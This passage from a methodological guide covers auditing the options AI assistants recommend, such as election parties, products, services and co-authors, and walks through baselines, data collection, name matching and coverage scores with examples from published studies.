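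The authority's most persuasive finding is that the BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never came first, even when the voter's answers exactly matched that party's positions. This finding does not depend on a view about how often each party should come first.

How often an assistant names each party does matter when a user asks which parties to consider without giving any views, because then no party is the best match. Suppose an assistant almost never names the CDA, a Christian democratic party that won 11.8% of the vote, or the SGP, a small Calvinist party that won 2.3%. The assistant is equally unfair to both if each of the 15 parties deserves an equal share of appearances, but if appearances should be proportional to votes, it is close to right about the SGP and badly wrong about the CDA.

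### Denmark and Hungary

A Danish team led by Stephanie Brandl built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's candidate test. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, the team collected data in February and March 2026 from models including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

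Candidates sometimes disagree with their own party, and parties field different numbers of candidates, so an uneven result could be partly legitimate. It is much harder to explain why a model would never put Venstre first, since Venstre has long been one of Denmark's largest parties. The Dutch pattern, in which chatbots sent voters to one large party on each side, does not seem to be general, because the Moderates are a centre party.

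The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) audited AI advice on Hungary's 2026 election against the stated standard that, in theory, a perfect AI would always recommend the party whose positions it had received. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (Liberties, 2026) reports preliminary results for profiles that copied the positions of the governing party, Fidesz, and its main challenger, Tisza. The researchers ran each profile ten times on the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Asked whom to vote for, Gemini identified Fidesz for the Fidesz profile in all ten runs but Tisza for the Tisza profile in only one. ChatGPT identified Fidesz in five runs and Tisza in none. With only ten runs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Tisza won the election decisively, GMX reported.

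All ten of ChatGPT's answers to the Tisza profile also discussed parties that were not standing. Recommending a party that voters cannot vote for is an error under any baseline, so an auditor should count such errors separately and report them first. Dutch journalists found a voting aid making this mistake in February 2026, according to a news report cited in the answer to the Tweede Kamer.

Liberties also applied a second standard. It objected that ChatGPT often matched Tisza's positions with the Democratic Coalition, a party with little chance of passing the 5% threshold for entering parliament, and that both assistants rarely mentioned strategic voting. A tiny party may be the best choice for a user who cares only about agreement on policy, while a user who wants to change the government may need a large one. Auditors have to specify which of these users they are assessing the options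 for.

### The user's own criteria

If users state what they want, an auditor can hold the assistant to that. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, did so with the survey answers of 6,022 people who had voted in the German election of 2025. Each respondent had given a position from 1 to 11 on three issues (taxes and services, immigration, and climate policy) and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash these numbers and asked which party each person should vote for. They also scored the seven main parties for each voter:

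score of a party = −Σ (importance of issue × distance between voter and party on that issue)

A score of zero means perfect agreement, and lower scores mean more disagreement on issues the voter cares about. The party positions came from a survey of country experts. Here is the calculation for an invented voter and three invented parties:

| | Taxes and services | Immigration | Climate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
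| Voter's position | 4 | 8 | 6 | |
| Importance to the voter | 2 | 5 | 3 | |
| Party A | 5 | 7 | 6 | −7 |
| Party B | 3 | 10 | 8 | −18 |
| Party C | 4 | 10 | 6 | −10 |

Party A is one point away from the voter on taxes and one on immigration, so its score is −(2 × 1 + 5 × 1) = −7, the best of the three. The expert model, as Atkinson and Saproza call it, recommends the party with the best score.

Gemini agreed with the expert model for just under 70% of voters. However, it recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of all voters, compared with 19% to 20% under the expert model and 15% who reported voting for the party. It recommended Die Linke, on the far left, to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% under the expert model. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert model matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and Gemini recommended the SPD to most of the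 people who lost a Die Linke match. Because these shifts mostly stayed on the same side of politics, an auditor who treated left and right as the only two options would have missed most of the skew, even though few German voters would regard the CDU and the AfD as interchangeable.

Measured by policy match, the advice would still have helped more people than it harmed. Just over half of the voters would have got a better match from Gemini's choice than from the party they voted for. For just over a third, Gemini chose the party they had voted for, and about 12% would have got a worse match. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most.

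These results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons, and the scoring method biases both. The expert model always picks the party with the highest score, so Gemini could equal it but never beat it. The voters' actual choices were easy to beat because people also vote on leaders, competence and many other issues, none of which counted toward the score, while Gemini was given only the three issues that did. A useful third comparison would be a simple rule, such as recommending the party closest to the voter on their most important issue. If that rule also improved the match for half of the voters, Gemini's gain would be less impressive.

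There are other reasons for caution. Real users rarely express their views as numbers, and they would not submit files of 20 respondents, as the researchers did. The experts may also have misjudged some parties. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may have rated the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts did, which would push voters who oppose immigration towards the AfD. An auditor could check this by repeating the calculation with the positions the parties themselves give to the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's best-known voting aid.

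The main advantage of this approach is that the standard comes from the person receiving the advice. Its weakness is that changing the weights can change the ranking. If the invented voter had rated taxes 5 and immigration 2, Party C would have scored −4 and overtaken Party A, which would still have scored −7.

### Omitted options that beat listed ones

No change in the weights can put Party B above Party A. Both are one point from the voter on taxes, and A is closer on immigration and climate. Economists say A *dominates* B, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An assistant that recommended B and omitted A would have made a mistake by the voter's own criteria, and the auditor could identify the mistake without knowing how much the voter cared about each issue.

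The same test works for products. Suppose a user asks for a cheap, light laptop with a long battery life. If the assistant lists one that costs €900, weighs 1.4 kg and runs for 10 hours, but omits one that costs €850, weighs 1.3 kg and runs for 12 hours, the user is worse off on every criterion they mentioned. In the airline case, Frontier's noon flight dominated United's later one in the same way.

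It also explains why the exact-match results from the Netherlands and Hungary are hard to dispute. If a party agrees with a voter on every issue, no other party can be closer to that voter on any of them.

Dominance is rare when the user names many criteria. If two options differ at random on three unrelated criteria, the chance that the omitted one wins on all three is 1 in 8. With ten criteria it is about 1 in 1,000, so an assistant can be seriously skewed without ever listing a dominated option. The test also covers only the criteria the user stated. The cheaper laptop may come from a firm with a terrible repair record, and a good adviser would take that into account. An auditor who finds a dominated option should look for such reasons before calling the omission a fault.

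### How far a score can depend on the list

Two respectable lists can disagree even when the right answer is a matter of record. *Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025) asked three models, without web search, to name the co-authors of 1,596 scientists. It checked the names against OpenAlex, which compiles its records from publications, and Google Scholar, which shows the co-authors scientists have listed on their own profiles. The average scientist had 172 co-authors in OpenAlex and 15 in Google Scholar, and the average Jaccard similarity between the two lists was only 0.08.

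With a fairly strict rule for matching names, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.33 against OpenAlex and 0.09 against Google Scholar. The looser rule that Kalhor and Mashhadi used for their main results gave 0.54 and 0.15. Under the stricter rule, an auditor with only one database could have reported that the model recovers a third of a scientist's co-authors or less than a tenth, depending on which one it was.

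Much of the gap comes from how the researchers calculated the scores. They asked the model for as many names as Google Scholar listed, so a typical answer could hold about 15. For Google Scholar, they divided the number of matches by the length of its list. For OpenAlex, they divided by the length of the shorter list, usually Google Scholar's. If 5 of the 15 names appear among the 172 in OpenAlex, the score is 5/15, or 0.33, whereas dividing by all 172 would give 0.03. The OpenAlex score is therefore closer to the share of the model's names that are real co-authors than to the share of OpenAlex's list that the model named.

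The longer list also produces more false matches. The researchers compared only surnames and accepted similar spellings. When they required near-exact spelling, which still counts "Wang" as a match for "Yang", the scores fell to 0.23 and 0.07, but the ratio between them hardly changed.

Some of the study's findings depend much less on the database. All three models were better at naming highly cited scientists' co-authors than less cited scientists' co-authors, by factors of 1.5 to 2.0 with OpenAlex and 1.9 to 2.3 with Google Scholar. Kalhor and Mashhadi also report that clinical medicine was an exception, with no significant gap. For DeepSeek R1 and Mixtral 8x7B, this is true with Google Scholar but not with OpenAlex. For Llama 4 Scout, clinical medicine was among the fields with a significant gap with OpenAlex.

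### Using several baselines

When no single baseline is clearly right, an auditor can use two or more and report which findings hold under each. The drug study did this by comparing the models' choices with both FDA approvals and actual prescriptions. The table shows the same check for the audits in this section.

| Finding | Baselines | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch election: chatbots put two parties first too often | Equal shares, votes cast, opinion polls | Yes, under all of them |
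| German election: Gemini recommends the AfD too often | Expert model, respondents' reported votes | Yes, under both |
| German election: Gemini gives voters a worse policy match | Expert model, respondents' reported votes | For 32% of voters against the expert model, but only 12% against their votes |
| Co-authors: models do better for highly cited scientists | OpenAlex, Google Scholar | Yes, under both |
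| Co-authors: clinical medicine is an exception | OpenAlex, Google Scholar | Only with Google Scholar |

Checking a finding against a second baseline is useful only if the two baselines are likely to have different faults. Two "best of" lists that copy from each other count as one baseline. Sales figures and expert ratings make a better pair, because expert ratings don't necessarily favor the popular products that dominate sales figures. Even if both baselines support a finding, it may be wrong, since both may overlook the same small or recent options.

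Bandy's warning about choosing among metrics also applies to baselines, so the auditor should name every baseline in advance and report the result for each, including any that weaken the finding.

### Standards set by the people affected

An auditor can also let the people affected by a system, rather than experts, set the standards for evaluating it, which Rezk and colleagues call participatory auditing. In late 2025 they held three workshops in Glasgow with 21 participants, who used a specially built search engine with two ranking methods, one that mostly matched keywords and one that used a neural network to judge meaning. The participants discussed what they wanted from search results, such as relevance, fairness and transparency, and described harms that measures of relevance do not capture.

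The researchers also deliberately manipulated one of the rankings in the workshops. Participants who had come to trust the more convincing ranking method examined its results less critically and let manipulations pass. An assistant that writes fluent, well-organised answers could easily have the same effect, so people should settle the standard before they see any of its answers.

In an option-set audit, participants are probably more useful for choosing the criteria than for supplying the names. A group of patients can say whether a list of therapists should include those with a six-month waiting list, or whether price matters more than distance. They are unlikely to know every therapist in the city, and a menu built only from names they remember would favour well-known therapists, as an assistant's answers may. The auditor can apply the group's criteria to a register of therapists.

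Choosing who sits on the panel is also a judgement. The Glasgow researchers recruited through their own campus, and most participants were under 35. In an audit of product recommendations, buyers want good choices and sellers want to be listed, so a panel of small manufacturers would set a different standard from a panel of shoppers. The auditor should say whom the panel represents and publish its disagreements, since averaging two opposed views may satisfy neither group.

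### Comparing answers only with each other

An auditor can avoid the dispute over menus by comparing the answers that two kinds of user receive, or the answers that two assistants give. But this comparison shows only whether the answers differ, so it misses any fault they all share. For example, comparing the drill lists with each other would not have revealed that Craftsman was missing.

### A decision procedure

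An auditor can choose a baseline by working through these steps before collecting any answers that count:

1. **Write the intended claim in one sentence.** It should name the user, the request and the suspected fault. If the claim is only that users receive different answers, or that answers are unstable, compare the answers with each other and skip to step 7.
2. **Look for an authority that has fixed the options.** A ballot or a current register will do. Count anything the assistant names that is unavailable or does not exist, and report it separately, because it is an error by any standard. If no such authority exists, build a menu and call it a sample.
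3. **List the criteria that the request states.** Check whether any omitted option dominates a listed one. If it does, and no unstated reason explains the omission, the auditor has a finding that does not depend on weights.
4. **If the criteria conflict, take the weights from the user.** Publish the scoring formula and the source of each option's scores. Then change the weights within reason and see whether the result changes.
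5. **If the request states no criteria, ask affected people to set them.** Do this before they see the assistant's answers. If that is impractical, choose a rule such as equal shares or shares in proportion to use, and explain why it suits the user in step 1.
6. **Apply the standard to the same prompts the assistant will receive.** The result is the expected share for each option. If the audit uses 100 profiles for every party, the expectation has to come from those profiles and not from the polls.
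7. **Add a second baseline that is likely to have different faults.** For a comparison between users, the noise floor is also essential. Decide now what to conclude if the baselines disagree. If a finding holds under one and reverses under the other, report the disagreement as the result.
8. **Save the choices with the frozen menu.** Include the baselines that the auditor considered and rejected, with the reasons, so that a critic can rerun the audit with one of those instead.

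## Collecting the assistant's lists and turning them into data

After freezing the menu and the baseline, the auditor has to decide what to ask the assistant, how many times, whether to ask through the chat window or the API, and how to turn the answers into lists.

### Choosing the questions

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, tested how much rewording a buying question changes the brands an assistant recommends, as when someone looking for customer-relationship software types "top CRM" instead of "best CRM". They reworded about 20 questions and ran each version 20 times on each of three model settings. The brands recommended for two wordings of the same question had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.288. The similarity fell to 0.135 when the rewording added a detail, such as a country or the size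 of the buyer's company. Answers to identical wordings, measured on a separate set of 50 questions, scored 0.50 to 0.61.

The lowest figure is not in itself a fault, since a firm in Germany may need different software from one in Britain. The figure of 0.288 is harder to justify, although some of the gap could come from using different questions for the two measurements.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes Fishkin's SparkToro study, in which 142 people each wrote a request for headphones for a family member who travels. Almost no two requests looked similar, but Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers.

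The two results are compatible because lists can look very different even when their leading names are fairly stable. Suppose four brands each appear independently in two-thirds of answers, and the other places go to names that never recur. Two lists of five would share 4 × (2/3)² ≈ 1.8 brands on average, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.2.

An auditor with a fixed number of runs should therefore usually use them to test more wordings. For example, if a brand appears in 90% of the answers to half of all natural wordings and in 10% of the answers to the other half, its overall appearance rate is 50%. An auditor who sends one wording 100 times will report about 90% or about 10%, with a misleadingly small margin of error. One who sends 100 wordings once each will usually get between 40% and 60%. Sending each wording two or three times also lets the auditor separate the effect of wording from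 random variation.

The best source is questions that real people have asked, such as the shopping questions Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used. For *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 50 patients' questions from an online medical consultation site and excluded any that addressed the reader as a doctor, to make them closer to what people ask a chatbot. Such collections overrepresent the people who post on these sites, and they don't exist for many topics, so auditors often generate questions instead.

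### Generated questions: ChoiceEval

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, March 2026) describes ChoiceEval, which generates questions from nine types of user. The researchers based the types on market research into consumers' values and lifestyles. For example, one type wants low prices and another wants convenience. GPT-4o adapts each type to a topic and writes questions that such a person might ask. For airlines, the type that cares about performance and quality became frequent flyers and premium service seekers, and one of their questions asked which airline alliances offer the most comprehensive benefits. The set has 23 questions for each type on each of 10 topics, or 2,070 in total, and the researchers checked them by hand.

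The researchers put each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in a fresh chat, in English, from Sweden, in March 2025. GPT-4o then read each answer five times and listed five recommendations from it each time. The five names listed most often became the option set, and a person merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France".

Averaged over the topics, each of the three models named its most frequent option in 70% to 76% of answers, and Tesla appeared in about nine in ten answers about electric cars. GPT-4o and Gemini named American options more often than European ones in all eight topics where the researchers compared regions. GPT-4o named American hotel chains about three times as often as European ones. Both models also named American options more often than Asian ones in most topics, but not for smartphones. DeepSeek leaned less towards American options overall,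 and for weekend trips it named European cities more often.

These figures describe models from early 2025. The American lean may arise partly because a model guesses that the user is American when a question is in English and mentions no country. That would explain why Verizon and T-Mobile led the answers about telecommunications, and why Gemini's ten most frequent weekend destinations were all in the United States. Rienecker and colleagues compare those destinations with the cities that attract the most international travellers, which is a poor baseline for a weekend trip. Their comparison for running shoes is more persuasive because the big brands sell in many countries. Four of the ten best-selling brands were American, three European and three Asian, but the models recommended mostly American ones. Adding "I live in Sweden" to the same questions would show how much of the lean comes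 from guessing where the user lives.

### Repeats and the noise floor

In the main part of the SparkToro study, volunteers ran each of the 12 prompts 60 to 100 times on each platform in November and December 2025. Identical lists were rare, at under 1% for ChatGPT and Google's AI search, and under 0.1% if the order also had to match. This is a strict test, since two lists of ten that share nine names count as different. The volunteers used their normal settings, so the variation includes differences between users as well as between runs.

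SparkToro's partner in the study, Gumshoe.ai, sells tools that track brands in AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that a brand's appearance rate over many runs is more stable than its position. However, Fishkin disclosed the partnership, said he had expected to find tracking pointless, and published the raw data. Search Engine Land lists questions he left open, including how many runs are needed for a reliable figure.

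To measure the noise floor, the auditor has to repeat a prompt while keeping everything else the same. With *n* runs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of answers, and

noise floor = 1 − average Jaccard similarity of those pairs

Jack and colleagues ran each of their 50 prompts 30 times within a day on each of four model settings, which gives 435 pairs of lists per prompt and setting. Average similarities were 0.50 to 0.61, so the noise floor, which is one minus the similarity, was 0.39 to 0.50. Two equally long lists with similarity *J* share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their names, so these lists shared roughly 67% to 76% of their names.

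To test whether a change affects the lists, the auditor compares how similar the lists are within each condition with how similar they are between conditions. Pu and colleagues did this for the API and ChatGPT. They sent each question three times through each, which gives three pairs of answers within each route and nine between them. "Clinical concepts" in the table are medical conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that the answer mentioned and the question did not.

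| What the answers contained | Routes compared | Similarity within a route | Similarity between routes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages cited (GPT-5.4) | ChatGPT and API | 0.175 | 0.109 | 0.07 |
| Web domains cited (GPT-5.4) | ChatGPT and API | 0.389 | 0.298 | 0.09 |
| Clinical concepts (GPT-5.3) | ChatGPT and API | 0.653 | 0.615 | 0.04 |
| Clinical concepts (GPT-5.3) | ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health | 0.654 | 0.645 | 0.01 |

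ChatGPT and the API share few pages (0.109), but two identical runs also share few, so the route accounts for only a small part of the difference. The gap in the last row is small enough to be chance.

The noise floor has to be measured on the same kind of answer as the result it is used to judge. In their larger brand audit, Jack and colleagues found that the web domains retrieved in simulated four-turn conversations had a similarity of 0.263 between repeats. They compare this with 0.50 to 0.61 for single answers, but those figures are for recommended brands. The single-answer figure for domains, with the same model and effort setting, is 0.40. The first turn of the conversations scored close to that, at 0.387, and similarity fell below 0.1 by the third turn.

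### Options that never appear

Repeats also determine how much an auditor can say about an option that no answer names. If the option's true appearance rate is *p*, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the appearance rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without an appearance | The true rate could still be as high as |
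|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 runs, 3 ÷ *n* is a good approximation. The bound applies only to the prompts, model and period that the runs represent. If all 60 runs used one wording, the option may be common with another wording. Craftsman, for example, was common when the request described a particular buyer.

The bound also applies to one option at a time. Suppose a menu has 40 options that each appear in 5% of answers. After 60 runs, each has a 4.6% chance of never having appeared, so the auditor should expect about two "omitted" options by chance alone.

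### The API, the chat window and web search

The API is easy to automate and lets the auditor fix many settings. The chat window adds parts that the auditor can't inspect, such as the system prompt (hidden instructions that a company places before the user's message). *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, distinguishes whether ChatGPT steers renters from whether a language model does so when it ranks flats. A test of the product can answer only the first question.

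An audit that uses only the API can miss what users see in the web interface. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, a study of German-language news, found that outlets with licensing agreements appeared more often in ChatGPT's web interface than through the API. According to The Decoder, the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks. Two outlets owned by Axel Springer, a licensing partner of OpenAI, accounted for about 13% of references on the web and 2% through the API. One of them, welt.de, was the most cited source on the web and the 61st most cited through the API. The comparison doesn't show that the licence caused the difference.

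Adjusting the API's settings doesn't reliably reproduce the chat window. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same test questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chat window. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts for five of the systems made the API's answers about as variable as the chat window's. But the typical gap in accuracy hardly moved, from 6.5 points to 6.4 (larger than 3.4 because these figures ignore the direction of each gap). The questions had correct answers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to lists of options.

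An auditor can't measure the difference between API and chat-window responses once and correct for it afterwards, because its direction can vary by model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found more harmful behaviour through the API for GPT-4o, but more in the chat window for GPT-5.

An API call with no system prompt is also only one test condition. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. They asked each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. These writing tasks changed the rankings more than rewording the question did. Each model also favoured richer, mostly Western countries more when asked the question on its own than it did on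 average across the five conditions. An auditor who wants to know what a shopping app recommends therefore has to test the model with the app's own instructions.

The effect of web search can depend on whether the auditor uses the chat product or the API. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested ChatGPT and the API with search on and off, running 401 prompts three times in each of the four conditions. With search off, the API was more accurate on both sets of questions, but with search on, ChatGPT was more accurate on one of them. This two-by-two design also suits an option-set audit. If the full version costs too much, the auditor can try search on a small sample first, as *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (2025) did before leaving it off for the main experiment. That paper studied ranking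 criteria and consistency, however, and an audit of which apps a model names would need stronger evidence that search made no difference.

An auditor making a claim about what the public sees should collect the main runs from the chat window, and add a matched API sample to explore causes if desired. Wang and colleagues turned off memory and personalisation, opened a fresh browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each question, and submitted each question through the chat window and the API within seconds of each other. They could not turn off Gemini's search, so they added an instruction not to use it, which changes the prompt. They also warn that companies' terms of service may forbid automated browsing.

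### What to log

Each run needs its own record, because an auditor often can't recreate the conditions later.

| Record | Why |
|---|---|
| Model name and exact version | An API name that ends in "latest" can point to a new model next month; a dated version is more stable |
| Date and time | OpenAI changes ChatGPT without notice |
| Country, network location and language | The assistant may infer where the user lives |
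| Subscription, login and memory | A user's history can change the answer, which a later section covers |
| Product mode | ChatGPT Health activated for only 42 of the 50 questions that Pu and colleagues sent to it |
| Search allowed, and search used | A model that may search can still answer from memory |
| System prompt, temperature and reasoning effort | Another auditor needs them to repeat the runs |
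| Prompt and full answer as displayed | For GPT-5.4, ChatGPT's copy button left out the opening lines that users saw |
| Refusals and failed runs | Dropping them silently changes every rate |

An auditor should also try to avoid collecting data across a model release. Pu and colleagues collected their main data between 1 and 22 April 2026, starting after one update to GPT-5.3 Instant and finishing the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. An auditor who can't avoid a release should alternate the conditions throughout, so that an update affects all of them equally.

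### From answers to lists

Some answers contain no list. In ChoiceEval, GPT-4o gave direct recommendations 97.5% of the time and Gemini 73%. A brand that appears in 80% of Gemini's lists would appear in 58% of all its answers, so the auditor has to say whether a rate is a share of lists or of all answers.

An answer may also name an option without recommending it, for instance as a comparison or a warning. In the larger audit by Jack and colleagues, GPT-5.5 mentioned more than twice as many brands per run as GPT-5.4 mini, but recommended only about 50% more (4.9 against 3.3). The auditor should label each name as recommended, mentioned or advised against. Mentions should be counted to test a claim that users never hear of an option, and recommendations to test a claim that the assistant steers users toward certain options.

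People and programs disagree about these labels. Jack and colleagues had two language models read every answer and counted a brand as recommended only if both did. The two models' lists of recommended brands for the same answer had a Jaccard similarity of 0.65 to 0.67, so some of the variation between identical runs may come from the extraction.

ChoiceEval has one model read each answer five times and takes a vote. This reduces random errors, but the model can make the same mistake every time. A person checked 15 questions per topic and agreed with every list. If that means 150 checks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 2%, by the same bound used for unseen options.

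Auditors can avoid most of this work by asking for a machine-readable list. Malthouse and colleagues requested only brand names in a fixed data format. But ordinary users don't write such requests, so the auditor should check whether a sample of free-text answers contains the same options. The laptop test in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* showed that this check also depends on the extractor.

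### Matching names to the menu

The last step is to decide which menu entry, if any, each name refers to. Malthouse and colleagues used a dictionary of aliases for each category, covering misspellings, abbreviations, parent brands and product lines. This works for a few dozen brands, but auditors need software for large catalogues, and the choice of software can determine the result.

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, then tested several ways of matching the recommended names to catalogues. One method, an automatic judge, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight similar catalogue entries and asked it which, if any, was the same item. A person labelled 201 names for comparison. Precision is the share of a method's matches that were correct, and recall is the share of the recommended names in the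 catalogue that the method found.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Error in the share of names counted as in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.970 | 0.496 | −31 points |
| Common word-overlap rule | 0.778 | 0.953 | +14 points |
| Automatic judge | 0.934 | 0.876 | −4 points |

Exact matching misses alternative titles such as "Se7en". The word-overlap rule matches two titles whenever one contains all the words of the other, so a short catalogue entry can match many longer names. When applied to the whole toy catalogue, the rule counted 93.8% of the sampled names as present, while the person found 48.9%. The off-menu rate for the same answers would have been 6% by the rule and 51% by the person's count.

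With the automatic judge, the models' off-catalogue rates were 0.6% to 2.7% for films, 12% to 39% for local businesses and 49% to 61% for toys. Ravikumar calls these names hallucinations, but a toy missing from a dataset may still be on sale. The auditor has to look up off-catalogue names elsewhere before calling them invented.

The judge's errors carry over into coverage. Of the 201 names, 129 were really in the catalogue, and the judge found 113 of them. It also wrongly matched 8 of the other 72, or 11%. If an auditor's judge performs equally well,

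expected matches = 0.876 × menu options named + 0.11 × off-menu options named

Suppose an assistant names 10 of the 20 options on a menu, so its true coverage is 50%. If it also names 5 off-menu options, the expected number of matches is 9.3, and measured coverage is about 47%. If it names 30 off-menu options, the expected number of matches is 12.1, and measured coverage is about 60%. Both calculations assume that each false match is to a different menu entry that the assistant did not name. The same judge's errors can therefore lower measured coverage for an assistant that names few off-menu options and raise it for one that names many.

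More runs don't fix the judge's matching errors. When the auditor pools the answers, a menu option that the judge misses in one run may match in a later one, but false matches also accumulate and inflate coverage. Repetition doesn't help if the judge never recognises a particular alias.

The judge's error rate also varied by category, as it disagreed with the human labeller on 2% of films, 8% of businesses and 22% of toys. An auditor can correct a measured share by subtracting the false-match rate and dividing by recall minus that rate, but only with enough hand-labelled examples. For films, Ravikumar had only three labelled names that were not in the catalogue, and the correction gave three of the four models an off-catalogue rate below zero.

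The person who labels the examples must also search the menu independently of the matcher. In an earlier round, Ravikumar took the candidate entries on the labelling form from the matcher under test, so any entry the matcher had missed was also missing from the form. As a result, the matcher's measured recall was 1.0 for the catalogue where it made the most errors, and he discarded those labels. For the same reason, the auditor should search the raw answers for every name an option goes by before reporting that it never appeared.

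## Scoring coverage, diversity and overlap

After matching the names to the menu, the auditor can calculate scores. The usual scores measure different things, and some of them can rise while the advice gets worse. The whole section uses the invented example below.

Suppose someone asks an assistant where to find counselling in their city. The auditor's menu comes from the city's health register and has ten services: private clinics A, B, C and D, online services E and F, public clinics G and H, and charities I and J. The auditor sends the question 20 times and gets five names each time. One of the names, X, is a private clinic outside the city, so it is not on the menu.

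| Names in the list | Runs |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, X | 6 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 5 |
| A, B, C, E, X | 4 |
| A, B, C, F, X | 2 |
| A, B, C, D, F | 1 |
| A, B, D, E, X | 1 |
| A, B, D, F, X | 1 |

A and B appear 20 times each, C 18 times, D and X 14 times each, E 10 times and F 4 times. G, H, I and J never appear. Of the 100 names in the answers, 86 are on the menu.

### Coverage and list length

The simplest score measures how much of the menu one user sees:

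coverage per run = menu options named in the run ÷ options on the menu

The average run names 4.3 of the ten services, so coverage per run is 0.43. That looks poor, but a list of five could never score above 0.50. *BEIR* (2021), a set of tests for search engines, describes the same difficulty with a query that has 500 relevant documents. An engine that returns 100 documents, all of them relevant, scores only 0.2. The remedy is to divide by the most that a list of that length could reach:

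capped coverage = menu options named ÷ the smaller of list length and menu size

In the example this is 4.3 ÷ 5, or 0.86. An auditor should be careful about presenting it as a separate finding from the off-menu share:

off-menu share = off-menu names ÷ all names

Here the off-menu share is 14 ÷ 100, or 14%, and the other score is the remaining 0.86. The two scores always add up to 1 when the lists are shorter than the menu. Neither shows whether options were omitted, because an assistant that gave every user the same five menu options would get a perfect score on both. A high off-menu share can also result from a problem with the menu.

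Coverage across runs measures what the assistant ever names in response to the prompt:

coverage across runs = menu options named at least once ÷ options on the menu

The assistant named all six options from A to F across the runs, so this score is 0.60, although no single user saw more than five of them. Adding runs can raise the score but never lower it. An auditor who looked at only five of the 20 runs, chosen at random, would have had a 28% chance of missing F. Scores are therefore comparable only between assistants audited with the same number of runs. The gap between the two kinds of coverage can be very large, as it was for the specialist brands in the audit by Jack and colleagues.

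List length also affects what goes into the list. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, had 43 models recommend one, five or ten researchers at a time, and checked the names against a database of publications. Among the names that matched real researchers, the share working mainly in the requested field was about 42 percentage points lower when the models were asked for ten names than when they were asked for one. Longer lists also resembled the whole population of researchers more closely, but Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that this is built into the measure, since one person cannot reproduce the mix of a population. To compare an assistant that usually lists three options with one that lists ten, an auditor can ask both for the same number, or score only the first three names from each.

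### Kinds of option

A user may care less about seeing every clinic than about seeing every kind of service. Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, proposed a score for the equivalent problem in search, where a student surveying a field wants documents on all of its branches. They called it subtopic recall. For options it becomes:

subtopic recall = kinds of option named ÷ kinds on the menu

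In the example, six runs name only private clinics, and the other 14 also name an online service. The runs average 1.7 of the four kinds, or 0.425 per run, and together they cover two kinds, or 0.50. List length doesn't explain the missing kinds here, because a list of five places has room for all four. Capped coverage was high, at 0.86, even though no run named a public clinic or a charity.

When a list has fewer places than there are kinds, the auditor can cap this score too. *Diversifying Multi-aspect Search Results Using Simpson's Diversity Index* (2021) divides by the number of places or the number of kinds, whichever is smaller. This cap assumes each option belongs to one kind, but a clinic that is both public and online would cover two kinds with a single option.

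The main weakness of subtopic recall is that the auditor decides what counts as a separate kind of option. Zhai and colleagues concede that divisions into subtopics are vague and subjective. Their topics had between 7 and 56 subtopics each. If the auditor of the counselling services merged public clinics and charities into "free services", recall across runs would rise from 2/4 to 2/3. The auditor should therefore fix the kinds at the same time as the menu.

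Repetition also doesn't affect subtopic recall. A list with four private clinics and one online service scores the same as a list with one of each. *FreshStack* (2025) uses an established search measure, α-nDCG, that multiplies the credit by 1 − α with each repeat. With α = 0.5, the list A, B, C, D, X scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875, since X gets no credit, while A, B, E, G, I scores 4.5. (The full measure also gives less credit to lower positions and divides by the best possible score.) A high α suits a user who doesn't know what kinds of help exist, but not one who has already chosen private care and wants several clinics to compare.

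### Appearance and first-place shares

The scores so far describe whole lists. For a single option, the auditor can report the appearance rate and a stricter figure:

first-place share = runs that name the option first ÷ all runs

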